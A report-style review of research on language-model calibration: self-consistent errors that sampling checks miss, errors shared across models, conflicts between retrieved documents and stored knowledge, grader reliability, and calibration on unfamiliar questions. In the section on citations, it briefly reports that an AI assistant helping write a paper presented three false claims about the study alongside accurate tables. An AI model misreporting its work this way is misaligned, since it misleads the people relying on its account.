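The study probably overstates the models' accuracy somewhat. All 50 statements count as false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The myths are also famous, and a falsehood that many people repeat and nobody refutes would be a harder test. On the other hand, 8% is only four statements, and a few of the 50 are open to dispute, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people.

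### Why asking again does not reveal the error

Agreement across samples is a common check on an answer. If the model gives an answer with probability q on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all give it is

q^k.

If a model gives a particular answer with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that it gives that answer on all 15 attempts is q^15. This is 86% when q is 0.99, 21% when q is 0.9, and about 1 in 33,000 when q is 0.5. The formula is the same whether the answer is true or false. Agreement across samples therefore indicates how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer, and it can be as concentrated on a widely repeated falsehood as on a fact.

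Semantic entropy is a popular refinement. It puts answers with the same meaning into one group and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Canada ten times. If it gives Toronto five times and Montreal five times, the entropy is 1, which is a useful warning. If it gives Toronto ten times, the entropy is 0, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers of Ottawa.

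Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one question set were identical in all ten runs. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They measured how well several signals separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

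| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Internal activity, classifier trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Internal activity, classifier trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on the errors that repeat. This is partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose answers agreed across attempts, while some correct answers vary. The other rows are more informative, because none of those signals were used in the selection and all of them still became much weaker.

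Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking whether repeated answers agree may therefore miss a larger share of a better model's mistakes. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely. A higher temperature would expose some of these errors, as it did for the confident errors that post-training adds.

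On hard questions, a model giving the same answer repeatedly can be weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used results from 53 students, who asked OpenAI's models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its answers with this level of agreement were wrong.

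Some of this agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When the researcher shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Shuffling the options is therefore a better check than repeating the identical question, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes regardless of the order.

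Developers can also try to make wrong answers less repetitive by training models on several wordings of each correct answer. When Li and colleagues did this, semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama 3 8B on trivia rose from 0.78 to between 0.81 and 0.82. On another question set it rose from 0.68 to as much as 0.75, but ordinary training on single answers produced almost the same result there.

### Reasoning leaves fewer errors, and they are more alike

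In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to isolate the effect of reasoning on errors. Each model can run with reasoning on or off, using the same weights.

Althoubi put each problem to each model eight times and calculated a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem are the same. If n answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the index is

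C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers.

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong: three are 12, two are 15 and one is 20. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 8/30, or 0.27. If five of the six are 12 and one is 20, the index is 20/30, or 0.67.

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

| Question set | 8B model, reasoning off → on | 32B model, reasoning off → on |
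|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC, competition mathematics | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

If reasoning had no effect, the chance of a rise in all ten comparisons would be 1 in 1,024. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the two models are closely related and answered the same questions. Many of the individual comparisons are also uncertain, and the largest rise, on AMC, is based on very few problems.

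The model also gets different problems wrong in the two modes. With reasoning on, it fails mostly on hard problems, which might lead to the same wrong answer for some other reason. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems left, and the index rose in the other nine.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. This can make agreement between attempts more trustworthy, even though two wrong answers are more likely to match. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model without reasoning is wrong on 40% of its attempts at a problem, with a collision index of 0.3. Two attempts agree on a wrong answer 0.4² × 0.3 = 4.8% of the time and on the right answer 0.6² = 36% of the time,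 so about 12% of agreements are wrong. If reasoning lowers the error rate to 20% and raises the index to 0.45, two attempts agree on a wrong answer 1.8% of the time and on the right one 64% of the time, so less than 3% of agreements are wrong.

In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers removed only about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not. Giving more weight to confident answers was not reliably better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set. In the 8B model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when it was on.

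### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Repeating an identical question tests only the randomness of sampling, so changing the prompt is a stronger test. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open models on the same multiple-choice questions in several formats. A model's overall accuracy hardly changes between formats, but its answers to individual questions do, which the paper calls "prompt multiplicity".

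| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: answers that changed | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 20% | 23% | 29% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 22% | 35% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% | 17% | 35% | 31% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 had the same accuracy on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions.

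Ganesh and colleagues count an answer as persistent if two randomly chosen prompts give the same result at least 80% of the time. With ten prompts, the same answer must appear at least nine times. By this standard, most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while a much larger share of those on Med-HALT were random. Persistent errors can be dangerous. When asked about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The base version gave varying answers.

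The contrast between the two sets fits the idea that misconceptions produce stable errors and ignorance produces unstable ones. But the researchers changed the prompts differently for each set. For TruthfulQA they reordered the worked examples before the question, and for Med-HALT they reordered the answer options, which can by itself change a model's choice. They did not reword the questions in either set, but they did in a third, built from Wikipedia, where the models made both kinds of error and changed their answers to roughly 40% of the questions.

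Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common methods for detecting errors really detect consistency. Their conclusion holds best for TruthfulQA, where all four methods they tried distinguished persistent answers from changeable ones, but none gave significantly different average scores to right and wrong answers. On each of the other two question sets, three of the four methods also distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Consistency is a reasonable guide to correctness when errors are mostly random, but when errors are persistent, a user needs an outside source.

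### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

A misconception is one explanation for a confident error, and ignorance covered by post-training is another. A third group of errors fits neither, because the model can give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, identified them with a three-step test:

1. The model answers a question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with random sampling. It passes if all six answers are correct.
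2. The researchers put the same question after a different introduction and look for a wrong answer.
3. They check whether the model's certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold. The threshold is the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model and the measure, between 10% and 40% of the errors that passed the first two steps also exceeded the certainty threshold. Post-training raised the measured certainty of these errors. In one test, about 20% of the base version of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

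The introductions were artificial. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, face a hard test and need only half marks to pass. Alice is the smarter student, but Bob is the one who answers. The text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. A model that continues it with a wrong answer may be predicting what Bob would say, so the error is weak evidence about how models respond to ordinary users.

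The errors were partly systematic. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, 27% of the high-certainty errors that appeared after either introduction appeared after both, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used more natural introductions, including plain requests for a clear and accurate answer. Among questions that three base models had previously answered correctly six times out of six, the models then got 4% to 5% of the trivia questions wrong and 7% to 11% of the questions that people had typed into Google. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may have caused some of the changes.

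Between 9% and 43% of such errors came with high certainty, so high-certainty errors probably affected between 0.3% and 5% of the questions that a model could reliably answer. They are rare, but the user has no warning of them.

A further experiment supports the claim that the models had the right answers stored. The researchers shifted each model's internal activity toward the pattern typical of correct answers. On trivia with the natural introductions, this corrected 16% to 21% of the errors on questions the model could answer, but only 5% to 6% of the errors on questions it had always got wrong.

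### What a second model is worth

When a model repeats a mistake, asking a different model helps only if the second model makes different mistakes, and the evidence is that models share many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, mostly on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

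Newer models also tend to choose the same wrong answers as each other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, which chance could explain.

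Tan and colleagues seem to contradict this, but the two studies count different things. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They included questions that the second model got right, and they counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

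A simple calculation shows how strongly agreement between two models suggests that their answer is right. Suppose each model is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions. In the first column, their errors are unrelated. In the second, they are both wrong on 10 questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the rate in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
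|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Only one right | 32 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 4 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 8% |

One model gets 20% of its answers wrong. When a second model agrees with an answer, the risk that it is wrong falls to 8%, which is still four times what it would be if the two models' errors were unrelated. Out of 100 answers, disagreement flags 14 of the first model's 20 errors, but it also flags 10 correct answers.

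It may seem best to choose a second model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

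When a classifier read each verdict from the model's internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two models with error rates of 20%, the formula gives shared errors of 9.8% and 8.2%. If the second model's error rate is 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, shared errors fall to 6.3%. The second model's accuracy therefore matters more than who made it. In the tests, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another kind of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families.

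Tan and colleagues found much the same when they used a second model to detect self-consistent errors. A classifier using only Qwen2.5-7B's own internal activity had an AUROC of 0.83. Using the activity of a larger model shown the same answer raised this to 0.87, whether the larger model was Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B. Classifiers using the activity of either of two 3-billion-parameter models did slightly worse than the one using Qwen2.5-7B's, although combining either model with Qwen2.5-7B helped a little.

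*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation, in which the second model only reads the first model's answer rather than generating its own. If the second model gives the words of that answer a low probability, the answer is suspect. However, both models would give a high probability to a misconception they had learned from similar text.

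Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the question set. It can't expose a consistent misconception, where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

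Faulty answer keys make models' errors look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of them chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But the key was right on most of the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong.

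## When a supplied document contradicts what the model has learned

When a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, the obvious remedy is to look up the answer. Many AI products therefore add a step called retrieval, which searches the web or a private collection for passages related to the question and places them in the prompt. The model then answers from both the passages and its stored knowledge, and the two may contradict each other.

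Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of how many food allergens US labels must declare. The answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023, but older leaflets and older training text give eight. There are four possible cases:

| Supplied leaflet | Stored knowledge | Always follow the document | Always follow stored knowledge |
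|---|---|---|---|
| Current: nine | Nine | Right | Right |
| Current: nine | Eight | Right | Wrong |
| Outdated: eight | Nine | Wrong | Right |
| Outdated: eight | Eight | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that always followed the document would repeat an outdated number from an old leaflet even if it had learned the correct one, but if it always relied on what it had learned, it would ignore a current leaflet. If both contain the same outdated number, there is no contradiction to alert anyone to the error.

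A contradiction should lower the model's confidence whichever source it follows. Suppose that documents are right on 90 of 100 questions and stored knowledge on 80, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never give the same wrong answer. Both are right on 72 questions, only the document on 18, only stored knowledge on 8, and neither on 2. The answer is always right when the two agree, but when they disagree, the document is right on only 18 of 28 questions, or 64%. A model that follows the document and always states 90% confidence is calibrated overall, but it is underconfident when the sources agree and overconfident when they disagree.

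### Other kinds of contradiction

Documents can also contradict each other, and a model's stored knowledge can contradict itself if the training text gave several answers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes tests on facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Documents changed models' answers most easily on facts that never change. This is the opposite of what retrieval requires, because it is supposed to update the facts that do change.

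In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested how well language models answer questions from sources that contradict each other. They invented records of 480 people's habits, with five sources for each person, including a planner, the person's own reports and device logs. The models gained almost nothing from the option to skip questions. The best one answered 70.0% correctly without that option. With it, the model answered 95.4% of the questions and got 71.0% of those right. A statistical method that had learned how each source tends to err scored 80.3%, and 85.3% when it skipped about a fifth of the questions. The comparison is uneven because this method had labelled examples to learn from and the language models did not.

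### Which source wins

Researchers usually create a conflict by finding out what a model answers without a document, then supplying one that supports a different answer. The result depends on the quality of the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, researchers replaced a name in an existing passage, and models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with only the name changed still contains details that fit the original name, which may reveal that the new one is false.

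Jeripity Venkata divides these conflicts into three "regimes". When the model is given only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most. If the model has already given its own answer, the main factor is how well it has learned the fact. An instruction about which source to use can override both factors.

The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each came with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often five models followed the false sentence. Well-known facts are in the top third by Wikipedia page views, and obscure facts are in the bottom third. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

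| Model | Document alone, obscure → well-known | After giving its own answer, obscure → well-known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 71% |

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time.

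Models follow false documents even on questions they can answer correctly. In another version of the test, the prompt included GPT-5.5's earlier answer. On the 279 questions it had originally answered correctly, it still switched to the false answer 98% of the time. This may be a reasonable reading of the prompt, since a person who puts a sentence in front of a question usually wants the model to use it, but the user still receives a false answer.

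In the set-up for the middle column of results, the prompt also included the warning "New source disagrees", which may account for some of the resistance. Page views predicted resistance, but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, a rough measure of how often its facts change, did not. This differs from Augenstein's result, perhaps because few facts about finished films change.

### Plausible documents and mixed instructions

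Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task and the plausibility of the document. They asked a model each question in several wordings to establish its stored answer, then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. A plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

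When told to rely on its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the answer it had learned 89.2% of the time if a supplied passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. Under both instructions, therefore, the source it was supposed to ignore still affected its answers.

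The instruction to use stored knowledge was much less effective here than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time. The models differ, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and their questions had more than one defensible answer. Their material is probably closer to what a search returns, so a one-line instruction may protect users less than the 6% figure suggests.

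These rates don't measure how often retrieval misleads users in practice. Augenstein reports that documents returned by real searches rarely contradict a model's stored knowledge, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document.

### Whether models report the conflict

A good reply to an unresolved conflict would give both answers and explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving models two contradictory passages, one of which agreed with the model's stored answer. Models had to identify both answers, and lost marks for missing one or adding a wrong one. When the contradictions were plausible, six models scored between 41 and 61 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 60. Models often failed to report both answers.

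In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the prompt did not ask for both sides. After giving their own answers and seeing the false sentence, four of the models gave one of the two answers in at least 94% of replies. DeepSeek V3 gave neither in 25.5% of replies, so its low rate of following the document partly reflects hedging and refusals. Replies were scored only on the names they contained, so it is unknown how many of the others mentioned the disagreement.

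### Graders that override the answer key

Researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers against a reference answer. The reference is also a supplied document, and it can contradict what the grader has learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. The graders then judged two answers to each question, one that matched the false reference and one that gave the original answer. Since their task was only to compare each answer with the reference, they should have accepted the first and rejected the second.

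The table shows accuracy on science questions before and after the change. The random replacements came from other questions. GPT-5 wrote the plausible ones, and the researchers kept only those that every grader, including GPT-5 itself, had identified as incorrect.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% → 36% | 92% → 79% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 50% | 99% → 77% |
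| Qwen3 30B | 99% → 49% | 92% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99% → 85% | 99% → 96% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 95% | 99% → 98% |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 50%, so Llama, at 36%, must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the grader would have given. This suggests that the graders could do the task but relied on what they had learned when the reference contradicted it.

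Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable graders remain vulnerable. This is true of larger models within some families, but GPT-5 lost at most three points on any of the four question sets. The risk is greatest with older graders and with answer keys newer than the grader's training data, because a correct, up-to-date answer can then look like a confident error.

Plausibility partly explains why models override a false reference but follow a false document. False references made by random replacement can be absurd. In one example, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was replaced with the name of someone who had never played football. Sun and colleagues found a similar failure when GPT-4o graded a reply that faithfully repeated a passage recommending motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was harmful.

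### What documents do to confidence

A document can make a model more likely to answer a question even if the document does not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a document sufficient if it provides enough information for a plausible answer to the question. They found that giving models documents reduced the share of questions they declined to answer from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o.

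Some of the extra answers were right, but many were wrong. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient documents. Questions with insufficient documents may also be harder, which could account for part of the increase.

Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the supplied documents were insufficient, so declining all such questions would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to decline by combining a model's stated confidence with an automatic judgment of whether the documents were sufficient. For the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points over using confidence alone, though it made no difference for Gemma on one hard set of questions.

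Even a sufficient document can be false. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a passage that traces the web's "404" error code to Room 404 at CERN, the physics laboratory. The passage is sufficient to answer which laboratory the code came from, but the story is a myth. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps searching until it has sufficient documents. This should reduce errors caused by missing information, but the system could still stop searching after finding a false passage.

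Stated confidence responds to false documents, though not enough. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o 200 science questions with different kinds of text:

| Supplied text | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 19.5 |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% | 7.1 |
| Half of the correct text | 94.8% | 82.0% | 12.8 |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% | 16.1 |
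| False | 87.5% | 67.5% | 20.0 |
| Correct and false together | 97.7% | 90.5% | 7.2 |

False text lowered GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy by about the same amount, so the model remained about as overconfident as it was with no text. But when the older GPT-3.5 received mathematics problems with worked solutions containing false steps, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

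Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested two open models with 8 billion parameters each by placing two unhelpful passages beside a correct one. When the extra passages were false, the models gave worse answers but stated about the same confidence as with the correct passage alone. When the extra passages were irrelevant, their confidence went up. GPT-4o's confidence fell when it received irrelevant text, but in that test it had no correct passage.

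Retrieval can still improve calibration overall, because it makes more answers correct. Across four question sets, Llama 3.1 8B's average expected calibration error fell from 0.54 with no documents to 0.46 with passages from a Wikipedia search, though both values are poor.

Extra text may also raise a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model rate its confidence in pieces of its own reasoning, with and without additional text in the prompt. On average, the model gave the same reasoning higher ratings when the extra text was present.

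Leading models have a similar problem when they search through documents themselves. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* asked each model 41 questions three times, using an invented collection of financial documents. With only the necessary documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, and 83% were right. With the full collection, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, and 81% of those were right, although its average confidence in them was still 98%. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. When it stated at least 90% confidence, 95% of its answers were right with the necessary documents and 89% with the full collection. The grading program rejected some correct answers because their form was unexpected, so the true accuracy may be higher for both models.

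### Confidence in the reading and confidence in the fact

High confidence may mean only that the answer fits the document, just as it may mean only that the answer fits a false premise in the question. If the model relies entirely on the document, the chance that its answer is right is roughly the chance that the document is right times the chance that the model reports it correctly.

Suppose 30% of the food allergen leaflets in a hospital's search system are outdated because they were written before 2023. A patient asks how many allergens labels must declare, and the search returns a leaflet that gives a number. The model has a 99% chance of copying the number correctly, but the leaflet has only a 70% chance of being current, so the answer has about a 69% chance of being right. If the model reports 99% confidence, it is accounting for copying errors but not for the chance that the leaflet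 is outdated. Answer probability has the same weakness, because once the prompt contains "eight major allergens", the token "eight" is a very likely answer even if the leaflet is outdated.

Suppose the model learned from recent text that the number is nine, but the search returns a leaflet from 2021 that says eight. The model follows the leaflet and wrongly answers "eight" with 99% confidence. Instructing the model to rely on its own knowledge would correct the error.

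In the reverse case, the model's training data ends in 2022, and the search returns a leaflet from 2024. Following the leaflet gives the right answer, "nine", also with 99% confidence. The instruction that corrected the first error would cause an error here. In both cases the user sees a clear document, an answer that matches it and 99% confidence.

Liu and colleagues trained models to disregard irrelevant passages, and to fall back on stored knowledge when the search returns false passages that contradict the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B's average calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.27, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.75. But the researchers acknowledge that a contradictory passage may be correct and the model's stored knowledge out of date.

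Dates would help in the leaflet example. A model that has learned of the 2023 change can answer "nine" and explain that a 2021 leaflet predates the change. A model whose training data ends in 2022 has good reason to follow a leaflet from 2024. If the leaflet has no date, the model should give both numbers or lower its confidence.

### What a citation adds

Unlike a confidence figure, a citation gives the user something to check. Before relying on a cited answer, the user needs to know that the document exists, supports the answer, and is accurate and current. The citation alone doesn't establish any of this. The model may have answered from stored knowledge and attached a document that only covers the same topic.

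A user can open the document to check whether it exists and whether it supports the answer. The 2021 leaflet and the passage about Room 404 would both pass these checks. The user can then look at the date and publisher, and compare the claim with a source that did not copy it.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* distinguishes a citation from a "receipt", which links each claim to a fixed file that someone else can inspect. Its author, Luis Sánchez, describes how Claude Fable 5, which he used to help write the paper, presented accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study in much the same tone. This is a single case, but it illustrates why users should check each claim separately, since a correct figure can make an unsupported sentence beside it look reliable. If the cited file is private and users can't open it, they can't use the citation to check the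 claim.

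## Questions unlike those the model was trained or tested on

A question is out-of-distribution if it differs in kind from the questions in a model's training data or in the tests of its confidence. The idea comes from simpler programs, such as one that has learned only to tell cats from dogs in photographs. That program has no basis for classifying an X-ray.

The idea is harder to apply to a language model, because its training text covers much of the internet and few subjects are entirely new to it. Outsiders usually can't search that text to check whether a question resembles anything in it. A question can also be new in one respect and familiar in another, so it helps to say what is new about it. For example, an exam question written yesterday may test a rule found in thousands of textbooks.

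| What is new | Example | Why confidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A later event | Who runs PayPal now? | The answer changed after the training data ended |
| A rare subject | What is a little-known botanist's birthday? | The training text gives the fact once or never |
| An unfamiliar task format | Which piece is secretly royal in a new version of chess? | The model knows chess but has had no practice at this task |
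| An untested domain | A tax question, for a model tested only on trivia | Nobody has measured how often its confident answers about tax are right |

A model's training may cover a domain well even if the model was never tested on it, so its answers there may be good, but the user has no test results to judge them by. Models are known to be weak on rare subjects, because post-training adds many confident errors about them.

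### How the mix of questions changes calibration

Suppose that a model gives many answers at 90% confidence. It is right on 95% of the familiar questions among them and on 50% of the unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of unfamiliar questions, then

accuracy = (1 − u) × 95% + u × 50%.

| Share of unfamiliar questions | Accuracy of answers given at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One in nine | 90% |
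| One in four | 84% |
| Half | 72.5% |
| All | 50% |

The model is the same in every row, but its stated 90% confidence matches its accuracy only in the second. A developer whose test had one unfamiliar question in every nine could truthfully report perfect calibration at this level. A specialist who asks unfamiliar questions half the time would find that 27.5% of the answers given with 90% confidence are wrong, not 10%.

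Changing the stated confidence in these answers to 72.5% would correct only the specialist's average. A better correction needs a way to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

*Jev-ToM* (2026) tested a model called Jev on several sets of questions about what other people know, believe and intend, and kept only answers with a probability of at least 90%. About 47% of answers passed this threshold on each of two sets, ToMATO and SimpleToM. Of the answers that passed, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% on SimpleToM. A developer who set the threshold on ToMATO and then tracked only how many answers passed would have had no warning of the higher error rate on SimpleToM.

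### From mathematics to facts

Developers can train a model to state accurate confidence, and several recent studies tested whether the skill carries over to other questions. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training rewarded the first figure for being close to the share of the model's attempts at the problem that were right, and the second for being high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong.

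The table gives the expected calibration error of the second figure before and after this training, and the accuracy afterwards.

| Test | 7B model: error | 7B model: accuracy | 30B model: error | 30B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.208 → 0.028 | 78% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 82% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.419 → 0.093 | 38% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 63% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 57% |
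| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 5% |

Training on mathematics improved calibration everywhere. On GPQA, the larger model was almost as well calibrated as on mathematics. The smaller model's confidence on GPQA fell to roughly the right level, but it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.585), so it was little help in deciding which answers to trust.

On SimpleQA, calibration remained poor, but at most 26% of the 30B model's answers can have been wrong at 90% confidence or more. This limit follows from the Brier score that Finlay and colleagues report, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model scored 0.214, and each wrong answer at 90% confidence or more adds at least 0.81 to the sum before averaging. A version of the model that the researchers had rewarded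 only for right answers scored 0.936, close to the 0.949 it would have got by claiming 100% confidence every time.

In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 mathematics problems with an existing method that rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. The model's calibration error fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on AMC, a set of competition problems, but only from 0.873 to 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The model got 81% of the AMC problems right but only 13% of Natural Questions, and its confidence did not drop nearly enough to match.

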